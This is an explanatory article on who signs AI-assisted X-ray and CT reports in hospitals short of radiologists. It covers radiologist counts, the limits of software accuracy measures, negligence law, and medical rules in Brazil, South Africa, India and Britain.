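# Clinician sign-off and accountability for AI-assisted imaging reports in low-resource hospitals

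## How imaging reports are made and signed where radiologists are scarce

An imaging report is the written interpretation of a medical image, such as an X-ray, CT scan or ultrasound. In most health systems, the report is written and signed by a radiologist, a doctor with specialist training in reading images. Sign-off means that a clinician, called the signer, adopts the text as their own and releases it for use in care. The released report carries the signer's name and credentials.

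Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now mark suspected disease on an image, sort the queue of examinations and draft text for the report. In most places a clinician still signs the report and is accountable for it. This assumes the clinician has the training and time to check the software's output, which is often not true in low-resource hospitals, where there aren't enough specialists, equipment, connectivity or money to report imaging in the usual way.

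### One chest X-ray, from request to treatment

Suppose a man with a three-week cough comes to a district hospital in Ghana. A medical officer, a doctor without specialist training, examines him, suspects tuberculosis or pneumonia, and requests a chest X-ray. A good request states the symptoms and the question the X-ray should answer, because the same faint shadow suggests different diagnoses in a 60-year-old smoker and a feverish child.

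The radiographer operates the equipment, positions the patient, takes the image and repeats it if the quality is poor. In a Ghanaian district hospital, this person may be a technical officer working under the senior medical officer in charge, according to an account of services in the late 1990s cited in *National inventory of authorized diagnostic imaging equipment in Ghana* (Bour, Sosu and colleagues, 2022).

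The image then goes to a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores it digitally so that a reader can open it on another screen, in the next room or in another city. A PACS needs steady power, a network and money for upkeep. Clinics without one find other ways to send images. South First's *X-ray machines that think* (2026), a news report on AI in X-ray equipment, says that scans in India reach distant radiologists by WhatsApp and email as well as through cloud systems.

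A reader opens the image, compares it with any earlier ones, and writes down the findings (what is visible) and an impression (what it probably means). The signer, often the same person, checks the text and signs it, taking on the legal and professional duties that come with a signature. The report goes back to the medical officer, who considers it alongside the patient's condition and then starts treatment, orders a sputum test, or sends the man home.

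The ward may first receive a preliminary report, which can guide urgent care but still needs confirmation, and later a final report, which is the signed record. If a trainee on night duty sees air trapped around a lung, the ward should act on that preliminary reading at once. The next morning a radiologist may confirm it and add a small nodule that the trainee missed. Somebody then has to tell the ward about the nodule, because the treating team has already read the preliminary report and may never open the final one. In a hospital with no radiologist, the preliminary reading may be the only one.

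A radiologist's report is useful even when the medical officer can look at the image. For *Radiologist workforce challenges and the burden of image interpretation in Ghana*, Ofori-Manteaw, Ofori and colleagues (2026) asked eight frontline doctors, half of them in district hospitals, about reading images. Some felt able to read a basic X-ray, but most valued a radiologist's report, particularly in complex or acute cases. One explained that a doctor without full training in radiology may mistake a shadow for something else. Several traced this difficulty to medical school, where one of them had learned image reading in a one-semester course. Whoever writes a report also commits to a statement, even if it is that nothing is wrong, and the report covers parts of the image that the requesting doctor had no reason to examine. The next clinician can compare a new image with the report and knows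 whom to ask about it.

### Images that nobody reports

Ofori-Manteaw and colleagues cite a national audit, part of the same research programme, in which 53.8% of Ghana's X-ray facilities had no radiologist on site. Only 19.7% had one full time, and 16.2% relied on remote reporting. Over half of the facilities said all their radiographs went unreported, though many of them perform more than 10,000 general X-ray examinations a year. Facilities with access to a radiologist usually got emergency reports within 24 hours and others in two or three days. The researchers cite a benchmark of four hours for urgent cases and 24 hours for the rest.

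When an image has no formal report, the medical officer still looks at it, perhaps shows it to a senior colleague, and treats the patient on that basis. One of the eight doctors admitted to "guesswork". Another did not know whether a report came automatically or only on request. A third described junior doctors in under-served areas who put off major decisions while they waited for a qualified reading. Radiographers see more X-rays than anyone else in the hospital, and some help informally, but Ghana does not authorise them to issue formal reports.

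Eight interviews cannot show how often patients are harmed when medical officers read images without writing a report. The researchers recruited through professional networks, did not interview radiologists and did not check the accounts against hospital records. The interviews do establish how such harm can happen. The practice also weakens accountability, because an unwritten reading has no signer and no text to audit later, and the treatment is the only trace of any error.

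The shortage of radiologists also changes what AI software should be compared with. In a well-staffed hospital the fair comparison is a radiologist's report, but in much of Ghana it is a tired medical officer's unaided reading, and the software may well be more accurate. A hospital that relies on this argument should measure how well its medical officers read images, because their accuracy varies widely and underestimating it will make almost any software look good.

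### How many radiologists there are

Nobody counts radiologists worldwide in a consistent way. The closest to an official count is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Medical imAGIng and Nuclear mEdicine global resources database (IMAGINE)* (2019), which covers more than 170 countries. Contributors supply the data voluntarily, and the agency warns that its accuracy depends on them. Devex's *Opportunities to improve the future of skilled workforce*, citing the agency's 2024 data, reports two radiologists per million people in sub-Saharan Africa and 93 per million in high-income countries.

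National figures show a similar gap. *A perspective on AI implementation in medical imaging in LMICs* (Marey, Ambrozaite and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures for Tanzania and Pakistan in the table below; LMICs are low- and middle-income countries. *An audit of licenced radiological equipment and personnel in Botswana* (Nlashwa, Sinvula and colleagues, 2024) took its count from the professional register. The South African figure comes from the professional council, as cited in *Doctors' perspectives on the quality of medical imaging in public hospitals*, and the Brazilian one from a 2025 national atlas, summarised in *Radiology in Brazil and the global resolution on strengthening medical imaging*. For richer countries, the European average comes from *Current status of radiologist staffing, education and training*, a survey of the 27 EU member states, and the United States figure from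 AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*.

| Country or region | Radiologists per million people | Count behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 1 | 60 for more than 58 million people |
| Pakistan | 2 | One per 500,000 people |
| Ghana | 3 | 0.31 per 100,000 people |
| Botswana | 6 | 15 on the register in 2021 |
| South Africa | about 16 | Nearly 1,000 for more than 60 million people |
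| India | about 19 | About 27,000 association members, early 2025 |
| Brazil | 109 | 20,453 certified radiologists |
| United States | 115 | 38,306 in practice in 2022 |
| European Union | 127 | Average; member states range from 51 to 270 |

The Indian row should be read with caution because published estimates range from under 15,000 radiologists to 20,000 or more for 1.4 billion people. South First gives approximately 20,000 and converts this to one per 100,000 people, "or roughly 22 per million". These two rates disagree, and both are wrong, since 20,000 radiologists for 1.4 billion people is about 14 per million.

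The best recent figure is the membership of the Indian Radiological and Imaging Association, which its president put at about 27,000 in January 2025 (Singh (2025), in *Presidential Address by Dr. Gurdeep Singh*). His predecessor had put it at more than 24,000 a year earlier (Vemuri (2024), in *Presidential Address by Dr. Naga Varaprasad Vemuri*). An undated congress page, AOCR 2025's *About IRIA*, lists more than 20,500 members, and the association had about 15,000 at the end of 2017. The rival estimates therefore seem to be the same membership count, copied at different dates as it grew.

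Membership is not an exact count of practising radiologists, because some members may have retired and some radiologists never join. The government cannot provide a better count. Medical Dialogues reported that in April 2025 a health minister told Parliament that India had 1,386,150 registered doctors, with no breakdown by specialty available. About 19 radiologists per million people is a reasonable working estimate for India, but the second digit is uncertain.

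Brady, Loewe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training* that a ratio of radiologists to population ignores how old the population is and how complex its imaging is. The ratio also hides where radiologists work. In Kenya, 74% of people live in rural areas, but 76% of radiologists work in urban ones, according to *Programmes for pathology*. Botswana's ratio is comparatively high, but Nlashwa and colleagues found that only three or four of the 15 radiologists were in public service. They assume that 17% of the population has private insurance, which leaves about two public radiologists per million for everybody else.

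Help from abroad is unlikely to close the gap. Britain has 103 radiologists per million people, including trainees (AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*), more than thirty times Ghana's density. But the Royal College of Radiologists' *2025 clinical radiology workforce census report* still puts Britain's shortfall of consultants at 32%. Countries with such shortages recruit from poorer ones. A Lancet Oncology commission on the cancer workforce projects a worldwide shortage of about 725,000 radiologists in 2050, including 275,000 in Africa and 389,000 in Asia (Radiology Business' *'Cancer crisis'*). The exact numbers in a 25-year projection deserve little trust, but nothing in the present figures suggests that the shortage will ease.

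### What the software gives the signer

Three kinds of AI tool have entered this workflow, and they leave the signer with quite different amounts of work.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks or scores suspected disease on an image without writing a full report. Soreta, Andom and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the AI Gap in Clinical Imaging*, describe how their own organisation, Partners In Health Lesotho, uses it. Five remote clinics take chest X-rays, remove the patients' identities and upload the images to a cloud server, where qXR, a CAD program from the Indian company Qure.ai, calculates a probability of tuberculosis. A radiologist in the capital, Maseru, reviews the image and the score and writes the final report, which the clinic can open immediately. The radiologist who signs the report still has to read the image, because a low tuberculosis score does not rule out a tumour or heart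 failure.

Triage tools sort examinations by urgency, or into likely normal and likely abnormal. The signer gets a reordered queue, usually with labels. South First describes one that the Bengaluru company 5C Network has built into X-ray machines made by BPL. In 15 to 20 seconds, it classes a chest X-ray as normal or abnormal and names the conditions it detects, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart. Its makers have set it to overcall lung nodules because they reason that a false alarm does less harm than a miss, but radiologists can change the setting. Choosing the setting is a clinical decision, and a hospital should know who made it. An emergency that the software wrongly labels normal drops down the queue and may wait longer than it would have without the software.

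Drafting models write report text for a clinician to check, edit and sign. Some write the impression from a radiologist's dictated findings, while others work from the image itself. Draft reports save the most typing, but they are also the easiest output to accept without interpreting the image independently.

The most common of these tools in low-resource hospitals is CAD for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Soreta and colleagues explain that countries with much tuberculosis screen whole communities by X-ray, which produces large volumes of one type of image with one main question, in programmes that lack radiologists. University College Hospital in Ibadan, Nigeria, also began with chest X-rays. Marey and colleagues report that the charity RAD-AID set up a partly cloud-based PACS there and added chest X-ray software validated on local images. Soreta and colleagues mention language models that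 write impressions only in a survey of the wider field; their own programme uses CAD.

In Lesotho, the share of tuberculosis cases detected rose from 22% to 63% within a year of the programme's start. This is encouraging, but the figures are unpublished programme data without a comparison group. The clinics also gained an upload link and a radiologist in Maseru at the same time as the software, and any of the three could account for much of the rise.

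Which tool a hospital can use depends a good deal on its internet connection, which also affects whether a signer ever sees the result. A cloud system like Lesotho's stops working when the connection fails. The 5C software runs offline on an ordinary processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, but the image stays on the machine unless the clinic chooses to send it for formal reporting, which makes it easier to leave the radiologist out.

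### How far to trust a "normal"

Vendors describe such tools with a few standard measures. Suppose the software examines X-rays from 100 patients, and an expert later finds 10 of the X-rays abnormal.

| | Software calls it abnormal | Software calls it normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal in fact | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Normal in fact | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal examinations that the software correctly flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of normal examinations that it correctly clears, here 72 of 90, or 80%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of examinations the software clears that are in fact normal, here 72 of 73, or about 99%.

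NPV matters most to anyone tempted to skip the second look, but it varies the most of the three measures between patient populations. In a chest clinic where 40 of every 100 patients have an abnormal X-ray, the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would miss 4 of those 40 and correctly clear 48 of the other 60. Its NPV would fall to 48 of 52, or 92%. One in 13 "normal" results would be wrong, compared with one in 73 before. Where only one X-ray in 100 is abnormal, a program that called every image normal would have an NPV of 99% while missing every abnormal X-ray.

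South First reports 5C Network's claim that an X-ray its system calls normal is normal 99.8% of the time. This figure is a negative predictive value, so it depends on the company's mix of patients. The company handles 6,000 X-rays a day. If the system called half of them normal, an error rate of 0.2% would mean it missed six abnormalities a day, which a radiologist might or might not catch.

Sensitivity and specificity can shift too. Soreta and colleagues expect commercial tools to do worse in new populations than in their published results, and note that a new X-ray machine or a vendor's update can lower performance later. Marey and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which one model's sensitivity fell by up to 33% in younger patients, probably because the training data contained too few of them. A hospital cannot learn about these problems from a vendor's brochure, so it needs a qualified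 person to read a sample of its own images.

### The people who can sign

Most remedies for bad software depend on a qualified person. In a 2024 address to the Indian association, Vemuri proposed that every imaging report should require a qualified radiologist's signature, just as pathology reports already required a pathologist's. His reason, accountability, is a good one. The proposal suggests that no such rule was then in force.

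Ghana has roughly 100 radiologists, or 0.31 per 100,000 people. Suppose a radiologist had to review and sign every X-ray report, and each took three minutes, which is probably more than a normal chest X-ray needs and less than a difficult one does. A single hospital with 10,000 X-rays a year would then need 500 hours of a radiologist's time, about three months of full-time work, excluding CT scans and teaching. Software can shorten the sorting and typing, but a trained person still has to look at the images, and a signer who cuts that step short is vouching for something they have not checked. The signature is the main safeguard against a wrong AI result, but few people are entitled to give it.

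## What a signature commits the clinician to

A clinician who signs an imaging report may have to answer for it to a professional regulator and a civil court. The regulator, usually a medical council, can examine whether the signer followed the profession's rules, and can warn, suspend or strike off a doctor who did not. The court can examine whether careless work injured the patient, and can order compensation. Prosecutors sometimes bring criminal charges as well, mostly after a death.

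The council can discipline a doctor even if no patient was harmed. Suppose a doctor signs 200 draft reports in an afternoon without opening a single image, and by luck every draft is correct. No patient can claim compensation, because none was harmed, but the council could still discipline the doctor for vouching for 200 readings the doctor never did.

### The elements of negligence

A patient who sues over a report usually has to prove the four elements of negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm. The labels vary between legal systems. Under the Romanian and European law discussed in *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, for instance, a claimant must show harm, a causal link and fault.

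Suppose the man who came to a Ghanaian district hospital with a three-week cough has a small nodule in his right lung. The hospital's CAD software gives the X-ray a low tuberculosis score, and the medical officer signs a report calling it normal. Two years later, the man has advanced lung cancer.

The signer's duty of care to the patient is rarely disputed. Even if the two never met, the signer released the report knowing that other people would rely on it to treat the patient.

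Breach means falling below the standard expected of a competent practitioner. Sihlahla, Donnelly and colleagues (2023), in *Legal and ethical principles governing the use of artificial intelligence in radiology*, explain that the test in South African law is whether the radiologist acted as a reasonable member of the profession would. They expect such a radiologist to assess the images independently. Whether a skilled reader would have noticed the abnormality and investigated it is then a question of fact, so missing a nodule is not automatically negligent. An expert witness who already knows about the cancer will find the nodule much more easily than anyone could have on the day, and a court has to allow for that. The low tuberculosis score would not help the medical officer much, because the software was not screening for cancer.

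To prove causation, a claimant must show that a correct report would have changed the outcome. If the nearest working CT scanner was a day's travel away and no surgeon in the region operated on lungs, a patient who needed lung surgery might have died at the same time even with a correct report. Claims are therefore harder to win where treatment is worst, and a hospital should not take a lack of lawsuits as evidence that its reports are good.

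The harm here would be the years of life the patient could have gained from earlier treatment. If a second reader had spotted the nodule the next morning and the ward had called him back, he would probably have no claim.

### When the signer relied on the software

AI makes breach harder to judge. Sihlahla and colleagues imagine a practice that uses Transpara, a program that marks and scores suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). The program rates a mass as very unlikely to be cancer, the radiologist accepts the rating and takes no further action, and three years later the same mass is an advanced cancer. In 2023 they knew of no court decision on such a case. They expect courts to gradually accept that a reasonable practitioner may follow the software, except when its mistake is obvious, because a tool that nobody may rely on would be of little use.

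That forecast is plausible for a radiologist who looked at the mass, hesitated, and deferred to well-tested software. It is much less plausible for one who never looked. A court would also want to know whether anyone had tested the tool on similar patients, and whether its maker intended it to rule out cancer or only to mark areas for a second look. Signers who record their own impression before releasing the report can at least prove that they formed one.

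The signer may face more risk in the opposite case, where the software marks the nodule and the signer dismisses it. The patient's lawyer will find the mark on file, and mock jurors have judged radiologists harshly in that situation. Aldhafeeri (2025), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, reviewed 38 papers and counted liability for findings missed by officially cleared tools among the unresolved problems. The review's figures for selecting those papers do not add up, so it is better evidence of scholars' concerns than of the law.

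### Scarcity and the expected standard

Courts have long had to decide whether to expect less of a doctor who works with few colleagues and poor equipment, and their answers depend on what the doctor lacked.

In Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority (1986), the English Court of Appeal held that the standard of care depends on the post a doctor fills and that inexperience does not lower it. A junior doctor had put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, which made the oxygen readings misleading. An X-ray showed the mistake, but neither the junior doctor nor the registrar who checked the film noticed it. The court cleared the junior doctor, who had asked a senior colleague for help, and found the registrar negligent. The House of Lords later ordered a retrial on causation, because excess oxygen was only one of several possible causes of the baby's blindness.

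Missing equipment is a better defence. In Jacob Mathew v State of Punjab (2005), the Supreme Court of India held that a doctor is not negligent for failing to use equipment that was not generally available at the time. Courts may also consider the type of institution. In Knight v Home Office (1990), an English judge accepted that a prison's hospital wing need not provide the same standard of care as a psychiatric hospital, but added that lack of money is not a complete defence.

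Judges have disagreed about whether the skill expected of a doctor depends on where they practise. In Van Wyk v Lewis (1924), a South African case about a surgeon who left a swab inside a patient, Chief Justice Innes thought ordinary practitioners owe their patients the same skill in the country as in the town. His colleague Wessels thought a court could not expect as much of a doctor in a country town as of one in a large city hospital.

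None of these cases involved AI, and English decisions are persuasive but not binding in Ghana, Kenya or India. Still, the cases suggest that a court would more readily excuse a district hospital for having no CT scanner than a medical officer for taking on a radiologist's role without the skill. A medical officer can reduce that risk by claiming less in the report, for example by writing "Limited reading by medical officer, no radiologist available, repeat X-ray if cough persists" instead of "normal chest". This wording also helps the next clinician see that they shouldn't rely on the report too heavily.

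The junior doctor in Wilsher was protected because there was a senior colleague to ask. Hitzeroth (2026), writing in *AI* on behalf of the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors in legal disputes, similarly advises clinicians to use AI only in areas where they already have expertise, and otherwise to consult a colleague who has it. In a hospital without a radiologist, that advice would rule out much of the software's intended use. Sihlahla and colleagues point out that AI supports specialists in rich countries, whereas in poorer ones it has to supply the specialist knowledge. A test based on what a reasonable radiologist would do is poorly suited to a hospital that doesn't have one.

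The state is partly responsible for scarcity. In Paschim Banga Khet Mazdoor Samity v State of West Bengal (1996), government hospitals had turned away a man with serious head injuries because they lacked beds and equipment. The Supreme Court of India held that the state could not plead lack of money, and ordered the state government to compensate him. Few patients injured by a hurried X-ray reading will bring a case like that, and the clinician who signed the report is much easier to identify.

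### Brazil

Government and professional documents on medical AI differ in force. Statutes bind everyone, and courts apply them. Professional rules bind registered practitioners, and a council enforces them through discipline. Strategies are not binding, but they show what a ministry plans to do.

In Brazil, *Resolução CFM N° 2.454, de 11 de fevereiro de 2026* (Conselho Federal de Medicina, 2026), issued by the federal council that sets ethical rules for doctors, took effect in late August 2026. It allows doctors to use AI only as support and leaves them with final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment. They must weigh the output critically against the clinical picture, use only systems that meet national rules, and record the use of AI in the patient's notes. Doctors who neglect these duties face professional sanctions, on top of any civil or criminal liability. The rule covers doctors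 in general, so it applies equally to a medical officer who signs a report.

Its two provisions on informing patients do not quite match. Article 5 gives patients a right to know when AI has been a relevant support in their care, but Article 11 requires doctors to disclose and explain any use of it. Read literally, Article 11 would cover software that only reorders the queue. The country's radiologists seem to prefer the narrower duty. The Colégio Brasileiro de Radiologia's *Nota Oficial* (2026) promises a standard sentence for reports in which AI played a relevant part.

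Doctors also get some protection from undue liability for failures attributable exclusively to AI, provided they can show diligent, critical and ethical use. The word "exclusively" makes this protection narrow. If a nodule was visible on the X-ray, the doctor should have seen it, so the failure was not the software's alone. The clause protects doctors more when reasonable care would not have revealed the fault, such as when a program miscalculates a volume that nobody can estimate by eye. The council can apply the clause in its own disciplinary cases, but a civil court hearing a claim for damages is probably free to decide otherwise.

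The directors of the Colégio Brasileiro de Radiologia take a stricter tone, calling the radiologist's responsibility "plena e inalienável" (full and inalienable) and writing that AI neither reduces nor transfers it. The resolution forbids doctors to let AI communicate a diagnosis without human mediation, and the directors read this as ruling out any automatic approval of reports.

Both bodies assume that the responsible doctor will catch a tool's errors in time, which is not true in many hospitals. The council classes a tool as medium-risk if a professional can catch its errors in time. On that basis, the college places most diagnostic imaging software in the medium-risk class, which needs less monitoring than the high-risk one. This reasoning holds where a radiologist reads every image, but not where a general doctor signs findings that they cannot check, because the safeguard that justified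 the classification is missing. Under Article 12, institutions are to consider the setting and the degree of human intervention in their own risk assessment, so a hospital without a radiologist could, and probably should, choose the high-risk class.

Parts of the resolution apply to managers. Institutions should not set targets or policies that override doctors' judgement, and nobody may penalise a doctor who departs from the AI output on sound technical and ethical grounds. The hospital's technical director oversees safe use. A hospital that adopts its own AI systems must also create an AI and telemedicine committee. The college extends this requirement to any institution that uses AI in clinical practice, which would be a heavier burden for a small hospital that has only bought a finished tool.

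### South Africa

The Health Professions Council of South Africa (HPCSA) registers and disciplines doctors and other health workers. In November 2025 it announced Booklet 20, its guidelines on AI. HPCSA's *Updated Ethical Guidelines* (2025) addresses the booklet to all practitioners who use AI-driven tools. Ignoring the booklet is risky, even though it is not a statute. HPCSA's *Guidelines for the Withholding and Withdrawing of Treatment*, the notice for a companion booklet, describes the council's guidelines as part of the standards it uses to evaluate misconduct complaints. Booklet 20 presumably has the same standing.

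Bowmans' *South Africa* (2025), a law firm's summary, sets out the main duties. The practitioner always makes the final decision on care. Practitioners should use only AI validated for reliability and cultural appropriateness. A hospital may not refuse or disadvantage a patient who declines AI. If software provides a district hospital's only same-day reading, the hospital needs another way to have that patient's image read, and sending it to a distant radiologist may take days.

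South Africa's medical association objects that the booklet makes practitioners fully accountable without defining meaningful oversight. It also wants foreign vendors to accept dispute resolution in South Africa. The council has power only over practitioners on its register, so when an imported tool fails, the local doctor may be the only person it can hold to account. The association proposes three risk classes. Software that informs diagnosis or triage would be in the highest, which would require local validation, stored logs and a way to report incidents. A chest X-ray program that Brazil's radiologists consider medium risk would probably be high risk under this proposal.

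Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, a binding statute, also bears on sign-off. It generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or other substantial effects on a person. The association warns that superficial human involvement may not be enough to avoid a breach. A doctor who signs AI drafts unread could therefore put the hospital in breach of the Act even if every draft is correct, though only a court can confirm that reading.

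### India's strategy and its existing law

India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare has proposed dividing liability according to who caused the harm. Under its *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (SAHI, 2026), liability could fall on the developer, the deployer (such as a hospital), the application service provider or the user. It would depend on the technical and clinical facts of each case, with compliance with safety, security and transparency standards as the basis for assigning it.

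This approach is fairer to a signer who receives faulty output with no warning. It is also less predictable, because neither the patient nor the doctor can know in advance who will be held responsible. Working out which party caused an error requires software logs and version records, which a small hospital may not have.

For now, SAHI changes little for clinicians who sign reports. The chair of the committee that wrote it describes it as guiding and enabling, not rigid or prescriptive. In Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026 Comparisons* (2026), the law firm JSA classes India's clinical governance of AI as policy, not yet binding law.

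Existing law still applies. As Chambers sets out, medical councils can warn doctors or suspend or cancel their registration, and patients can seek compensation from consumer commissions or civil courts. Under the criminal code, causing death by negligence can bring up to five years in prison, or up to two for a registered practitioner performing a medical procedure. In Jacob Mathew, the Supreme Court held that a doctor can be convicted only if the negligence was gross. Contracts between a hospital and a vendor can divide the cost of a failure, but they do not remove anyone's statutory duties.

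### Unsigned AI reports in India

Indian doctors often say that an unsigned AI report has no legal standing. Suvarankar Datta, a radiologist and AI researcher, made the claim after a research report from AIIMS, a public hospital in Delhi, spread online. In Medical Dialogues' *Controversy erupts after AIIMS New Delhi X ray report*, he bases it on "multiple laws", and in MedBound Times' *AIIMS Delhi's AI-Generated Radiology Reports*, he adds that there is "no grey area". Several Indian texts are relevant to the claim, but they vary in how far they support it.

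The firmest source is a statute, *Section 34 in National Medical Commission Act, 2019* (Indian Kanoon, 2019), which allows only people on the state or national medical register to practise medicine or to sign a medical or fitness certificate, or any other certificate that the law requires a doctor to sign. The copy on Courtbook, another legal database, also allows only registered practitioners to give expert medical evidence in court. Software cannot register, so it cannot sign these certificates or give expert evidence about a finding in court. But an ordinary X-ray report is not clearly a certificate that the law requires, and the section covers registered practitioners of any specialty, so it does not reserve reporting to radiologists.

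The Medical Council of India's *Telemedicine Practice Guidelines* (2020) are an appendix to the professional conduct regulations for doctors. According to the International Bar Association's *India's new telemedicine guidelines*, AI platforms may assist a registered practitioner but may not consult with patients or prescribe. This restriction supports the claim for remote care, though an imaging report is not a consultation or a prescription in the usual sense.

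Two official replies to information requests deal directly with signing radiology reports. *Physical Presence of Doctor must to Authenticate Lab, Radiology Report* (Singhania, 2019) reports the Medical Council's 2019 reply that a doctor must be physically present to authenticate laboratory and radiology reports. Rohit Jain, a doctor, later asked the Council's successor, the National Medical Commission, whether the telemedicine guidelines permit remote signing. MedBound Times' *Doctors Cannot Use Remote Authentication to Sign Lab Reports* quotes the answer as "No", followed by the irrelevant explanation that the guidelines do not cover remotely operated surgery. Chambers also lists teleradiology among the applications that the guidelines recognise. Replies to information requests are weak authority for so broad a prohibition. Taken literally, these two would stop a radiologist in Mumbai from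 signing reports for a rural clinic, and Indian radiologists do this kind of remote signing every day.

Facility rules mention radiologists but do not specify who must sign reports. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare (2022) requires CT centres to display the name and qualification of their radiologist, so patients can see who is attached to the centre but not who read the scan. Goa's rules, reproduced by Legitquest, define a diagnostic centre as one where a radiologist supervises the imaging.

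The comparison with laboratories is of limited help, because sources differ on who must sign a laboratory report. Datta says that a trained specialist must sign every pathology report too, and an earlier Medical Council directive required a registered doctor to sign or countersign laboratory reports (Oneindia's *Only qualified doctors can sign lab reports, says MCI*). But a document from the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare (2025) describes an arrangement in which technicians sign laboratory reports and are legally liable for the content, and a doctor countersigns "wherever necessary".

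An unsigned AI report in India probably carries no weight as a doctor's opinion, because no doctor has given one. The claim that only a radiologist's signature is sufficient has much weaker support, since the radiologists' association was still proposing such a rule in 2024.

### Nepal, Kenya and Nigeria

Nepal's rule on what a doctor may sign, the Nepal Law Commission's *Regarding issuance of certificate by the registered Medical practitioner*, predates AI-assisted imaging reports. It covers birth and death certificates and certificates of physical or mental fitness, but not imaging reports or AI. A Nepalese hospital that buys chest X-ray software therefore can't use the rule to decide who signs the results, and should settle this in a written policy before the software arrives.

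Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 and Nigeria's of 2023 are general privacy statutes that apply to some medical software. Each gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them, with exceptions that include consent. Neither provision is about imaging or sets out how closely a clinician must look before a decision stops being solely automated. As in South Africa, a decision might still count as solely automated if the clinician signs without looking at the image.

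### The Royal College's draft in Britain

Britain is a useful contrast because its radiologists, though short-staffed, read most of what they sign. In 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists opened a consultation on a draft of *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*. Under the draft, radiologists keep medicolegal responsibility for interpreting the image whether or not they used AI, and must verify any report that a language model writes. The draft has no equivalent of Brazil's protection for doctors when the system alone fails. It is professional guidance and would not bind a court, though a judge might well consult it on what competent radiologists do.

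The college attaches conditions that make the responsibility easier to bear. Vendors should declare which abnormalities their software looked for in each examination and its sensitivity and specificity for each. The AI analysis should also be complete before the radiologist starts reading.

Even in these well-funded hospitals, RCR members worry about liability and have limited trust in the tools' accuracy, according to the college's January 2026 position paper on AI regulation. AI had increased the workload in 37% of radiology departments and made no difference in 56%. The draft would therefore leave responsibility with signers, most of whom have gained no extra time to exercise it.

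| Text | Kind | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| India: National Medical Commission Act 2019, section 34 | Statute | Courts |
| South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria: limits on solely automated decisions | Statutes | Data protection regulators and courts |
| Brazil: Resolution 2.454/2026 | Professional rule | Regional medical councils |
| South Africa: Booklet 20 | Professional rule | HPCSA |
| India: Telemedicine Practice Guidelines 2020 | Professional rule | Medical councils |
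| Brazil: radiology college's note | Professional advice | Nobody directly |
| Britain: Royal College's draft | Draft professional guidance | Nobody directly |
| India: SAHI | Strategy | Nobody |

### One answerable person

Putting one name on every report has practical benefits. The ward knows whom to ring when the report does not fit the patient. The signer has a reason to look carefully, since their registration depends on it, and a hospital that finds a run of errors can trace them to the signer and retrain that person. A named signer also makes it harder for the vendor, the hospital and the doctor to blame each other while the patient waits. In its explanatory text, the Conselho Federal de Medicina likewise warns against using AI to dilute or conceal professional responsibility.

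The objection to holding the signer responsible is that nobody can fairly answer for something they could not control. A medical officer might have 90 minutes at the end of a clinic to sign reports on 60 chest X-rays, which leaves 90 seconds for each, including opening the image. The software gives a tuberculosis score of 0.12, but the medical officer does not know how well it performs on local patients or that the vendor updated it last week. Signing under these conditions determines who will be blamed for a mistake but does little to prevent one.

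Some rules try to give the signer real control. Brazilian doctors have a right to clear information about an AI system's limits and may refuse to use one that lacks proper validation. Hitzeroth urges clinicians to ask for training, to reject outputs they think are wrong, and to resist deferring to software merely to avoid blame. These rights are most useful to a radiologist, who can read the image without help. A medical officer whose only second opinion is the software may read the image less accurately with it switched off, and under the Brazilian resolution a doctor who switches it off takes responsibility for that choice.

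Reports should still have a named signer, but the objection limits what the signature should mean. One person can reasonably be responsible for explaining a report, correcting it and telling the ward. That doesn't mean the same person should take all the blame for a bad purchase, an untested update or an impossible workload, which managers and vendors control. To make signatures meaningful, a hospital should cap the number of reports per session, show signers the images as well as the draft text, tell them what the software looked for, and let them leave a report unsigned and send it to a radiologist. A signer who receives the text but cannot open the image should refuse to sign.

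## Choosing who signs when there are too few radiologists

A hospital with too few radiologists has five possible signers: an on-site radiologist, a remote radiologist, a junior reader whose reports a senior countersigns, a radiographer trained to report, and the doctor treating the patient. Most hospitals will need a combination, because the best signer for a head CT at midnight may be the wrong one for 80 routine wrist X-rays.

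### The five signers compared

| Signer | Legal authority | Training | Delay | Patient's history | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local radiologist | Full | Specialist | Minutes to days, depending on the queue | Can read the notes or ring the ward | A full salary | Backlog, and no cover during leave |
| Remote radiologist | Full if registered where the patient is; disputed in India | Specialist | Half an hour to several days | Only what the request states | A fee per report | Failed upload, or nobody to discuss the case with |
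| Junior reader, senior countersigning | The senior's signature makes the report final | Partial | Quick preliminary report, slower final one | Good if the junior is on site | Two people's time | Senior signs without opening the image |
| Reporting radiographer | Established in Britain; none in Ghana | Radiography plus a reporting course | Minutes | Meets the patient, may not see the notes | A salary and the course | Misses findings outside the area of training |
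| Treating doctor | Usually yes, as a registered doctor | Often one short course at medical school | None | The fullest | Time taken from the clinic | Finds what they expected and stops looking |

The default reader is usually the treating doctor. Non-radiologists report most trauma X-rays in Africa, according to *After-hour trauma-radiograph interpretation in the emergency centre of a District Hospital*. In South African district hospitals without a radiologist, doctors must interpret the X-rays they request. *Checklists for interpreting chest radiographs* notes that these doctors have sometimes asked radiographers for help.

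Countersigning saves a senior reader's time only if they skip some images. A senior who opens every image spends nearly as long as they would have spent reading it first. The ward gets a preliminary report sooner and the junior learns, but the hospital can produce barely more final reports. If the senior opens only a sample, the junior effectively signs the rest, and each report should state whether the senior saw the image. In the Wilsher case, the Court of Appeal found the registrar who checked the X-ray negligent, but not the junior doctor.

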